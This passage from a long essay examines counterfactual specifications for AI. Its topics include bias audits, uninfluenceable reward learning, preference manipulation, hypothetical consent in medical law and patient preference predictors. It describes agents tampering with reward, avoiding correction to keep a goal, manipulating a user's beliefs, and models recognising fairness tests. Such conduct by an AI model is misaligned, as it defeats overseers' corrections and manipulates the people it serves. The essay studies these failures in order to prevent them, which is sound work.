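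Removing identity details from messages needs the same judgement. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) presents a method that neutralises only the identity details that are not critical to the question. The method could safely hide Maria's sex when she asks about tax, but it should not hide it when she asks about her abdominal pain.

### What a passed test supports

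When a swap produces no significant difference, researchers should first establish whether the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. To check their method, they planted artificial differences in the triage rankings. The method recovered a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but for a difference of 0.10 the margin of error included zero. For hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported, but they could not do so for lending or triage.

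The models' behaviour may also depend on whether a request looks like a test. When four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When they were later asked what such a request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties might reflect the fact that the applications were otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications also differed in quality, where the models volunteered that they were being tested only 2% of the time. In those rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as belonging to any group.

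A careful report of a passed test gives the edit, the models and their settings, the kind of question, and the largest effect the data do not rule out. Young and Matthews can report that, for every model they tested on the clinician's 50 cases, changing the stated identity or the name moved the average pain rating by no more than about a quarter of a point. This is useful to a hospital that runs one of those models with the same prompt on similar cases. Because the result is an average, individual patients' ratings could still have changed.

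A hospital needs two further claims to say it would have treated Mark the same if he had been a woman. The first is about what she would have written and what her records would have contained, which swapping the attribute doesn't show. The second is that the same treatment would have been right for her, which it might not have been for pain low on the right side.

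## Reward people would have given without the AI's influence

Some specifications require an AI to pursue the goals that people would have given it if it had not been there to influence them. These specifications rely only on changes that people can make, such as switching a chatbot off, whereas nobody can find out what Mark would have written to the chatbot had he been a woman.

Reward functions, the rules that score how well a system has done, are hard to write down, so designers often have the system learn one from people's answers, ratings or corrections. If the system acts while it is still learning, it can change what people tell it. For example, a shopping assistant that learns from customers' ratings could get high ratings by finding what customers need, or by persuading them to be content with less.

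### Three instructions about an envelope

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the problem with an envelope that contains a reward function. An agent could receive any of three instructions:

1. Maximise the reward that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago.
2. Maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour.
3. Maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had turned you on.

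Under the first instruction, the agent can only find out what the envelope contains. Under the second, it can write an easy reward function and put that in the envelope. Under the third, it can still write its own note, but it can't learn from that note what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

Armstrong and colleagues call learning uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. To define this exactly, let μ be the environment, which determines what the agent will observe after each action, and let h be the history, the full record of actions and observations. A learning process gives each reward function R a probability after each history. It is uninfluenceable if that probability has the form

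P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The first factor says which reward function is correct in each environment, and the second says what the agent has learned about its environment. By looking around, the agent can change the second factor but not the first.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it ends up with on average. In the paper's example, a child who will become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

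- If the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favour, asking either one reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. The process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. The process is not riggable, but it is still influenceable. In a family where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the "correct" career depends on whom the child asks, so it is not a fact about the family.

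The last case can still cause problems, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one whose victory is rewarded, so the process is not riggable. The agent will press the switch anyway, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

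Riggable learning can be worse, because it can lead an agent to give up reward with certainty on every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother costs one point whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from medicine. Yet asking the father would have been better by the standards of either career alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent whose learning process is not riggable never gives up reward in this way.

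### The default policy

The third instruction also applies beyond the envelope example. Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The designer first chooses a default policy, the fixed behaviour that the AI is assumed to follow in the counterfactual situation. The construction then has three steps.

1. Take one environment μ. In that environment, the default policy would produce each history h with some probability, P(h | default, μ).
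2. After each of those histories, the original learning process would give the reward function R a probability, P(R | h).
3. Multiply the two probabilities and add up the results over all histories:

P*(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default, μ) × P(R | h)

The right-hand side does not include the agent's real actions, so P* depends only on the environment, as the definition requires, and can replace P(R | μ) in the earlier formula. For the family whose parents disagree, banking is correct with probability 1 if the default policy is to ask the mother, while each career has a probability of one half if the default policy is to toss a coin to choose a parent. Armstrong and colleagues consider the counterfactual oracle, an earlier proposal, to be a version of this construction.

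### The parents in the gridworld

The construction was tested in a small simulated world of twelve squares. The money that a banker wants is one square north of the agent, and a doctor's stethoscope is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Taking the money earns 10 if banking is correct, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is correct. Taking either one ends the episode.

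The standard agent accepts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it asks nobody, its reward is an even mixture of the two careers. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so the correct career is whichever one she would name.

| What the agents know in advance | Standard agent | True score | Counterfactual agent | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
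| Both would say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but on either career | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the second setting, the standard agent already knows what either parent would tell it. But as long as it doesn't ask, half of its reward comes from banking, so it values the money at 10 ÷ 2 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would reduce its maximum reward to less than 1.

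In the third setting, the standard agent expects to average 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and in those cases it follows the wrong advice and scores −0.3. In the fourth setting, the counterfactual agent doesn't carry out its default policy, because the father's answer is perfect evidence of what the mother would have said.

All the true scores assume that the mother is right, because the designers chose a default policy that goes to her and treated the resulting reward as the correct one. If they had chosen a default policy that goes west, the father would have been right, and the standard agent would have scored 5.2 instead of 2.45. Some of the standard agent's faults do not depend on that choice. Visiting the mother to hear a known answer wastes 0.4 points whichever career is correct, and avoiding two parents who agree is a mistake whichever of them has authority. The third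 result does depend on it, since it shows only that an agent that listens to the father does badly at following the mother.

### Twin networks

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same idea as a causal diagram called a twin network, most of which is drawn twice. The agent chooses the actions in the first copy, and a fixed "safe" policy chooses them in the second. The agent then judges what happens in the first copy by the reward function that the user would have settled on in the second.

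Following Pearl's three steps, the agent uses actual events to learn about the user, replaces its own actions with those of the safe policy, and works out how the user would then have set the reward. No causal path leads from the agent's real actions to this counterfactual reward function, so it gains nothing by tampering with the actual one. It may still have a reason to find out what the user would have said, which is usually welcome but could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

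Their running example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the reward. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard agent uses these tiles to make both rewards positive and collects everything. Suppose a counterfactual agent has learned how the user makes corrections, and its safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. It can work out that the user would have rewarded diamonds under that policy, so it collects diamonds.

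This calculation requires that the user sets the reward by the same process in both copies, and that the agent can learn that process. Suppose a robot makes so many mistakes that its owner gets tired and starts to approve everything without looking. Unless the model includes her tiredness, her present behaviour is a poor guide to how she would have treated a robot that made no mistakes.

A more serious drawback, which Everitt and colleagues point out, is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, suppose a household robot's safe policy is to stand still, but the real robot knocks over a vase while cleaning, and its owner adds a penalty for broken vases. She might never have thought of the penalty if the robot had stood still, in which case the counterfactual reward does not include it. The construction excludes whatever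 people say because of the robot's conduct, including complaints about its mistakes as well as opinions it has planted.

A designer can reduce this drawback with a safe policy that asks the owner about vases and many other things, but she has to think of the questions beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues accept a similar limitation. A learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so an uninfluenceable one requires a lot of careful work in advance.

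### Direct learning and current-reward optimisation

Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual approach with two others. In direct learning, the agent treats the reward function the user intends as an unknown fact, and what she says and does as evidence about it. Influencing what she says would not change that fact, so the agent has no reason to do it.

The agent does need to know how her words relate to her intentions. Suppose it starts out thinking she is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the designer assumes she names the one she wants 90% of the time. If she says "rocks", the agent becomes 90% confident that she wants rocks. But if its own earlier remarks would have made her say "rocks" in either case, her answer carries no information and the odds should stay even. The agent never observes what she intends, so it cannot learn the 90% figure from experience and the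 designer has to supply it. If the figure is wrong, the agent may believe an answer it prompted itself or dismiss a sincere correction.

The counterfactual approach doesn't need this figure because it relies only on what the user would have said, whether or not she would have been right. An agent can learn to predict that. Direct learning has a better target, but it assumes that she has a definite intention to discover.

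The other approach, current-reward optimisation, has the agent judge all future events by the reward function it has now. If Θₖ stands for the reward function at the present time k, the agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

where each S is a future state of the world. Replacing the reward function tomorrow will not raise this total directly. It could still affect the total through the agent's later behaviour, so the results depend on whether the agent plans for that.

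| Agent | What it does with the rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|
| Standard | Makes both rewards positive and collects both |
| Current reward, planning for later changes to its goal | Avoids the user, keeps its mistaken goal and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring later changes to its goal | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning, trusting the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
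| Counterfactual | Collects the diamonds that the user would have rewarded |

The third agent in the table accepts corrections, including those prompted by its own mistakes, because it plans as if its present goal will govern all its future actions. This is false whenever somebody corrects it, so the agent also relies on a hypothetical, but one about its own future rather than what people would have said. The drawback is that it doesn't prepare for a change of goal. Direct learning and counterfactual agents can allow for several goals that they may turn out to have, which may make them more careful about side effects.

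Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns by one of the uninfluenceable methods but ignores the possibility that someone will change the method. The agent then has no reason to resist if users decide the method is causing problems and replace it.

### Whether "not switched on" is definite

The objection to counterfactuals about immutable attributes does not apply here, because engineers can leave an AI switched off without changing anyone's history up to that moment. But something else will happen instead, so "not switched on" has different versions, just as weight loss does. Suppose a firm's planning software learns its goals from the staff. Without it, the staff might have used a rival product, planned by hand or called the help desk, and each could have left them with different priorities. A default policy is more precise because it specifies what the software would have done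 after every possible history. If the policy is to do nothing, the designer still has to specify what the staff would have known about the software's inactivity.

Over short periods, it is also clear whose reward the specification refers to. The people who would have filled the envelope an hour later are the people who are there now. This is less clear over several decades, because an AI that affected who met and married whom would also have affected who was born.

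The third condition, that the change can be separated from what stays fixed, amounts here to the assumption of stable mechanisms. The fourth can be met even when chance affects what people would have said, because the construction assigns a probability to each reward function.

Evidence is easier to get here than for race. The firm could switch the software off on randomly chosen days and ask the staff for their goals. This would show the software's average effect, but not what the staff would have said without it on a particular day when it was on. A firm may be content with goals that are right on average. But the experiment works only if the software's effects wear off overnight. If it has already changed how the whole firm thinks, a day without it will not show what people would have wanted if they had never had it.

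### Four ways to suppose that something did not happen

A designer also has to decide how much of an AI's actual knowledge should carry over into the supposed situation. A courtroom example separates four possibilities. RM is on trial for murder. A journalist blurts out that he took part in a gang brawl, and the judge tells the jury to proceed as if he had not. One juror thinks that taking part would almost certainly prove bad character, and that bad character would almost certainly mean guilt. She has also seen the gang's tattoo on his arm, and she knows that every member of the gang took part in the brawl.

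1. In a causal counterfactual, she sets "RM was in the brawl" to false, cuts it off from its causes and keeps her observations. She then has to explain why a journalist and a judge would talk about something that did not happen. Perhaps there is a conspiracy against RM. But nobody needs to frame a guilty man, so she begins to think he is innocent.
2. In an evidential counterfactual, she treats his absence from the brawl as something she has discovered, and cuts nothing. Now the tattoo needs an explanation as well. Perhaps somebody is going round tattooing people in their sleep.
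3. In a closest-world counterfactual, she changes some of her observations too. She imagines a trial with no outburst and no tattoo, and judges RM on the remaining evidence.
4. In a closest-model counterfactual, she changes her own point of view. Suppose she is an old friend of RM who watched him plan the brawl for days. She would have to deny too many of her memories to reach a nearby world, so she reasons as a juror who had never met him would.

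The judge clearly does not want her to infer a conspiracy. Pearl's three steps would avoid that inference because they recalculate whatever follows from the change, and without a brawl the journalist has nothing to report. But the result depends on the direction of the causal arrow between gang membership and the brawl. If gang members went to the brawl because they were members, RM is still a member but stayed at home. If the brawl was an initiation, he never joined and has no tattoo.

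An AI that estimates what people would have wanted had they left it off is in a similar position to the juror, since its messages and logs are all evidence that it was on. Suppose its engineers would have left it off only if they had found a dangerous flaw. On the evidential reading, the AI pursues the reward the engineers would have written when alarmed by such a flaw. On Pearl's reading, the AI is off for no reason, and the engineers write the reward they would have written on an ordinary day. Both rewards may be well defined, so the designer has to specify which one the AI should pursue.

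The evidential reading can also fail to give any answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals. A published election forecast might influence the result, so they suggest that the system could predict events in a simulated world where it does not exist or does not affect anything else. They expect its answers to approach a unique correct probability as computing power increases, except in avoidable special cases where the conditional probability is undefined.

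The probability of C given A is

P(C | A) = P(A and C) ÷ P(A)

which has no value when P(A) is zero. A system that was certain of its own existence would be dividing by zero if it simply conditioned on not existing. Lewis's account has a similar gap for impossible antecedents. An intervention avoids the division, because it replaces an equation in the model and does not look for cases in which the system is absent.

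### When preferences change

People's preferences change over time, whether or not an AI influences them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's successive preferences an AI should satisfy.

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he rates conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. After seeing some, he becomes a believer and rates further ones at 100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three rounds of nothing score 30. An AI that maximises the total will turn him into a believer, although he would have hated the idea beforehand.

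In a second example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to. He would dislike life as a poet. The paper compares eight objectives, which treat the two men as follows when each starts with his original preferences.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each moment | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His preferences at that moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
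| Final reward | His preferences at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial reward | His preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | His preferences at that moment, which the AI may not alter from their natural course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
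| Myopic reward | His preferences at that moment, with no thought for later ones | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The natural-shifts objective, with inaction as the default policy, is the closest to the envelope's third instruction. It protects Bob, who would never have become a believer on his own. But a preference that the AI did not influence can still be for something that will change the person. Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI, so the AI satisfies it and leaves him in a life that he rates at −10 in every period.

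The constrained objective prevents this by forbidding the AI to change how anyone's preferences develop, but in most of the paper's examples the AI can then do nothing. ParetoUD allows influence if the AI's policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be made better under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another. For Bob, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

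They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but afterwards she will have more energy and be glad of it. The ratings and transitions are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories, so any formula that uses only those numbers must treat the two cases alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Someone may think the trainer shouldn't nudge Diana either, but that is a judgement about autonomy, and the numbers are not evidence for or against it.

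### Choosing a baseline

Even where uninfluenced preferences are the right standard, "without the AI" needs a practical meaning, because a video site without a recommender still has to show its users something. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) approximate having no recommender with one that picks items at random, and call the resulting preference changes natural shifts. They train a model on past interactions to forecast how users' preferences would develop under other recommenders. They then penalise recommenders whose choices would suit users much less well if the users' preferences had shifted naturally.

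In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. By the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, it did 35% worse than one that considered only users' immediate response, which did 40% worse than one trained with the penalty. These results therefore show that the method can detect and reduce such shifts when people behave roughly as the model assumes.

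Random recommendations also influence what people come to prefer. If 70% of a site's videos are about football, a random recommender will show mostly football, and the "natural" preferences will reflect what people happened to upload. The researchers claim only that their baseline is one kind of change they trust to be fairly safe, and they accept that their method will also penalize some harmless recommenders.

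Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use the counterfactual to limit the AI's influence rather than as the goal. At each time, they measure the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have under the AI's policy and those expected under a baseline policy. They limit both the distance at any single time and the sum of the distances over the whole period.

Suppose we rate a reader's interest in long articles from 0 to 10. Over three months, it would stay at 6 without a news app but fall to 5.5, 5 and 4.5 with one. The distances are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which add up to 3, so the app exceeds a limit of 2. If the baseline is instead a rival app under which her interest would have been 5.5, 5 and 5, the distances add up to only 0.5 and the app stays within the limit. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, but suggest that minimal intervention may suit some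 settings and that a human tutor might be a better baseline for an educational system.

A limit allows for small errors in the baseline, which helps when nobody knows exactly what a person would have wanted. But the comparison uses expected preferences, so opposite effects can cancel out. If the app were equally likely to raise the reader's interest by three points or lower it by three, the expected change would be zero. Kusner and colleagues rejected a fairness test based on averages for the same reason.

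Kanwal and Tran also warn that a baseline without intervention is not enough when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. An app that talks a gambler out of gambling may move his preferences as far from the baseline as one that encourages him to bet more, so a limit on that distance would treat the two apps alike.

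## Consent people would have given and wishes they would have on reflection

An unconscious woman arrives at a hospital and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, but they go ahead anyway. If asked why, they will probably say that she would have agreed had she been awake. This is hypothetical consent, which a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions.

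A hospital could tell its advisory software to recommend whatever the patient would have agreed to. For this woman, the instruction meets the five conditions about as well as any counterfactual specification can. The imagined change is small and late, since she only has to be awake for a few minutes in the same bed. She would have the same memories and values, and the transfusion would carry the same risks. Her family can also report what she has said about such treatment, while other patients have left much less evidence of what they would have agreed to.

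### Patients who could never decide

American courts use the term "substituted judgment" for trying to reach the decision a patient would have made. The doctrine began with an 1816 English case in which the court allowed a gift from the estate of someone who was not competent to make it, and tried to act on the motives that would have moved that person.

*Eichner v. Dillon* concerned Brother Fox, an 83-year-old member of a religious order who was on a respirator in a permanent vegetative state. He had said beforehand that he would not want this. New York's highest court held that hospitals must respect such a statement after the patient loses the ability to decide, so the case hardly needed a counterfactual. Earle Spring's case did need one, and Braucher reported in *In the Matter of Spring* that a Massachusetts judge found Spring "would, if competent, choose not to receive" the dialysis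 that was prolonging his life. His wife and son, who had brought the case, could at least draw on the years when he had made his own decisions.

Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to make such decisions. In 1976 he was 67, had a mental age of under three and communicated by gestures and grunts. He had lived in state institutions since 1923. His doctors found he had a form of leukaemia that is always fatal. Chemotherapy had a 30% to 40% chance of producing a remission, which would probably last between 2 and 13 months. Even with a 40% chance and a full 13 months, the average gain would be about five months in remission (0.4 × 13 = 5.2). The drugs would make him sick and weak, and staff might have to restrain him during treatment. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, in little pain.

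Most people who can choose in this situation choose chemotherapy. The judge nevertheless decided against it, and the highest court in Massachusetts agreed. Saikewicz died that September, before Liacos set out the court's reasons in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977).

Liacos thought that most patients' choices were poor evidence of what Saikewicz would have chosen. Most patients know why they are in pain, and hope makes it bearable, but Saikewicz would not have known the reason for his. For a fair comparison, we would need to know how many people would accept chemotherapy if they were told only that something strange and painful would happen to them, that they might be tied down in an unfamiliar place, and that they could not understand the benefits. Liacos contrasted this with the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose father wanted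 to turn off her respirator. Anyone else with her injuries would have been in the same condition, so it was more reasonable to consider what most people would want.

The court's test was what Saikewicz would have decided if he had been competent, "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The court had to imagine him as competent when he made the decision, because otherwise there would be no decision to look for. But it also had to imagine that he would be incompetent when he lived with the result, because a man who understood his treatment might well have accepted it, as most people do.

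Among cases about consent, Saikewicz's comes closest to a counterfactual about an immutable attribute, because no available action could have made him competent while leaving the rest of his history as it was. The antecedent, "if he had been competent", can also be read in at least two ways.

In one, he gains the ability to reason for an hour and knows that he will lose it again. His life up to then is unchanged, so he is clearly still the subject of the question. But he would have to weigh a few more months of life against fear and pain, and he had never formed any view about death or the future. His behaviour is relevant because it showed some of his reactions to what happened around him, but it could not show how much he would have cared about living until the spring. For Pearl's first step, we would have to infer his background factors from his actual life, which gives almost no evidence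 about the ones that matter most.

In the other version, he has been competent since birth. He would then have had views about death, but he probably would not have spent half a century in institutions, and nobody can say whether he would have been cautious or inclined to take risks. It is also unclear why the wishes of someone with such a different life should determine what happens to the man in the hospital.

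The same court acknowledged the difficulty in a later case, *Guardianship of Doe*. Jane Doe was 33 and had a hereditary disease that had destroyed most of her brain function. She had been fed through a tube since 1982. Abrams, writing for the court, called substituted judgment for a person who was never competent "a legal fiction", but defended it as a way to give such people the same right to refuse treatment as everyone else.

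Massachusetts judges had to consider five factors: the patient's stated preferences, her religious convictions, the effect on her family, the side effects, and the outlook with and without treatment. Doe had no stated preferences or religious convictions. The judge treated her parents' views as "the best mirror" of her wishes and concluded that she would have chosen to stop the feeding. The decision may have been right, but the reasons for it came from her condition and her family. A judge deciding what was best for her would have used much the same evidence.

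In *Matter of Storar* (1981), New York's highest court declined to stop blood transfusions for John Storar, a 52-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability and terminal bladder cancer. His mother wanted them stopped because she thought he would have refused them if he had been competent. An expert had said that asking what he would have wanted was like asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

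Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 5-306A*, courts that authorise certain treatment plans must provide for a review at least once a year, and the reviewer must still consider the patient's position "if competent". A designer who gives software the same instruction should expect it to work for patients like Spring, but for patients like Doe she should specify the factors to weigh, because the counterfactual does not determine them.

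### Why hypothetical consent might matter

Suppose everyone agrees that the unconscious woman would have consented. Her consent is then definite but still hypothetical, and someone may ask why hypothetical consent should make anything permissible.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this objection against John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice on the grounds that people would agree to them under fair conditions. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (Stark, 2000) calls it the standard indictment. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is not a pale form of an actual one but "no contract at all". If I would have agreed to a rule, I presumably had reasons to, and those reasons may show that the rule is fair. My imaginary agreement adds nothing to them, though an actual agreement would have.

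Stark replies that Dworkin's objection applies only where we would expect actual consent to matter. Some philosophers use imaginary agreements to work out which moral principles are correct. People have a duty not to harm others needlessly whether or not anyone has agreed to it, so the lack of an actual agreement does not count against this method. By the same reasoning, the objection has little force against a designer who uses an imaginary agreement to choose general rules for an AI. It has much more force if the AI does something to a particular person that would normally require her permission.

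In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) defends hypothetical consent even in cases of that kind. Enoch starts with two objections. The first, from Dworkin, is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless people use it. Similarly, water that would have been there under other conditions does not help a thirsty person. The second objection has the form of an argument.

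1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as wanting to see her children again.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to see her children again.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work.

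Enoch accepts the argument as far as the fourth step but rejects the fifth. The same reasoning would show that chemistry explains nothing in biology, because chemical properties depend on physical ones. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a cell is affected only by whether the substance dissolves, then solubility is a better explanation than any one of those structures. Similarly, a patient might have consented because she feared death, trusted doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in each case, the doctor need not know the patient's reason, and her consent is what the cases have in common.

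This reply suits conditions such as "had she been conscious" and "had she known that the bridge was unsafe", because it does not matter why she would have agreed. It suits "had she been rational" less well, because we usually have to decide what there is good reason to do before we can say what a rational person would agree to. Those reasons may well justify the act without her hypothetical consent.

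The first objection needs a different answer. Enoch suggests asking why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent could serve the same purpose. Examples of five patients who need a transfusion help to distinguish two purposes of consent. In these examples, Christian Scientists refuse transfusions on religious grounds.

| Patient | Response to a transfusion | Enoch's judgement about giving it |
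|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, with no objection | Would consent if awake | Permissible |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse if awake | Permissible |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse if awake | Morally problematic |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses | Problematic, because he is refusing |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | More problematic still |

The second and third patients would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake, and both would accept it if they were perfectly rational, assuming that reason supports neither the man's fear nor the woman's religion. Enoch thinks the difference is that the man does not identify with his fear and would like to be rid of it, while the woman's faith is central to how she understands her life. A transfusion would frustrate a desire in both cases, but only the woman's desire comes from something she regards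 as part of herself.

Enoch calls this concern non-alienation: people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve it, because an unconscious person still has commitments and doctors can treat her in keeping with them. The other concern is sovereignty, which is about who has the final say. In Enoch's example, a daughter won't pass her father the salt because she is worried about his health. No one has deep commitments about salt, but once he insists, the decision is his. Telling him that he would have chosen differently under better conditions wouldn't change that. Sexual consent is a much more serious example. We care so much about each person having the final say over sex that nothing hypothetical can override a refusal.

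The distinction explains why people disagree about hypothetical consent, and it gives designers a fairly simple test, which is whether anyone can ask the person. When nobody can, she mostly cannot exercise her sovereignty, and it makes sense to act on her commitments. But when an assistant could message its user before spending her money, even a very accurate prediction that she would say yes does not give it her permission.

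Acting on someone's commitments is still difficult. Enoch describes a Christian Scientist who is sincerely committed to refusing transfusions but would have given in and asked for one if he had been awake and afraid of dying. His commitments conflict with his hypothetical consent, and Enoch is unsure what the doctors should do. Enoch also warns that we may not want the state to decide which beliefs are central to its citizens. The warning seems to apply equally to a company whose software makes that judgement in hundreds of hospitals.

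### Predicting what a patient would choose

In most hospitals, relatives predict which treatment a patient who can't decide would have chosen. In 2006, David Shalowitz and two colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients answered questions about treatment for hypothetical illnesses and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, predicted the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand.

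Software could therefore help. One proposal is the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model that learns from what a particular patient has written and said. Critics doubt it would be accurate enough. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends the proposal and sorts the technical objections into four groups.

- The models are not accurate enough for clinical use.
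- It is hard to design and validate the prompts.
- The models work by chance and do not understand what they learn from.
- An inference from a patient's past to her present wishes can never be certain.

The last objection would also rule out relying on a sister's prediction, which is not certain either. The first objection is more serious, because language models do sometimes contradict themselves and change their answers when a question is reworded. But patients do this too. If a patient would accept an operation that "90% of people survive" and refuse one that "kills 10%", her answer depends on the surgeon's wording. A better predictor will not remove that dependence, so the specification has to include the wording.

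*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) raises a different doubt. A language model learns to write like the patient, but what it writes may not express the choice she would make. The paper allows that a P4 can be accurate if her messages contain relevant evidence, such as earlier remarks about treatment, her attitude to risk or the religious values that shape her decisions. The output is then based on something she said, but a program that found the remarks and showed them to her doctor might be nearly as useful, and the doctor could check them.

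Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a predictor. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would accept a treatment and 20 would refuse it.

| Predictor | Correct about the 80 who would accept | Correct about the 20 who would refuse | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts acceptance | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Uses each patient's own record | 64 | 16 | 80% |

The first predictor does better than the average surrogate in the 2006 review, even though it uses no information about individual patients. But it is wrong about every patient who would have refused. Liacos objected to this kind of error when he wrote that the majority's vote does not determine an individual's choice. A hospital that cares about people with unusual commitments needs to look at the two middle columns.

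Researchers can test a predictor on people who can still make their own decisions, by asking what they would want in various situations and comparing their answers with its predictions. A good result shows that the predictor can predict what such people say when someone describes an illness to them. It is weaker evidence that the predictor can predict what they would say once they were ill, because illness can change what people are willing to put up with. Researchers could ask them again after they became ill, but only if they could still answer.

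No such test covers people like Saikewicz, because they cannot provide the answers researchers need for comparison. Using a model trained on competent people to predict his wishes would mean assuming that he resembled them. The patients who can answer may also differ from those who cannot, much as people who apply to law school differ from those who do not.

A test also does not show that the researchers are measuring the right response. A predictor that learned what patients say at the bedside would predict that the man with a fear of needles would refuse a transfusion, and the hospital would let him die. If it learned patients' deeper commitments instead, it would predict that the frightened Christian Scientist would refuse, though he would actually have asked for the blood. Asking patients after they recover does not settle which predictor is better because, as Enoch points out, a Christian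 Scientist might be happy to have survived and still have had a commitment that the doctors should have taken into account.

### What a better-informed person would want

Predictors are meant to identify the wishes people have, or would have with small changes. Some specifications go further and refer to the wishes people would have after learning more and thinking longer. Their appeal is clear when someone is about to drink petrol because she thinks it is gin. A helpful assistant should not pass her the glass.

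Philosophers such as Richard Brandt and Peter Railton built theories of what is good for a person on this idea. In a simple version, something is good for you if you would want it when fully informed. Being fully informed has to include more than knowing facts like the contents of a glass. To choose between life as a nun and life as a jazz musician, Ana would need to know what each is like for someone who has lived it.

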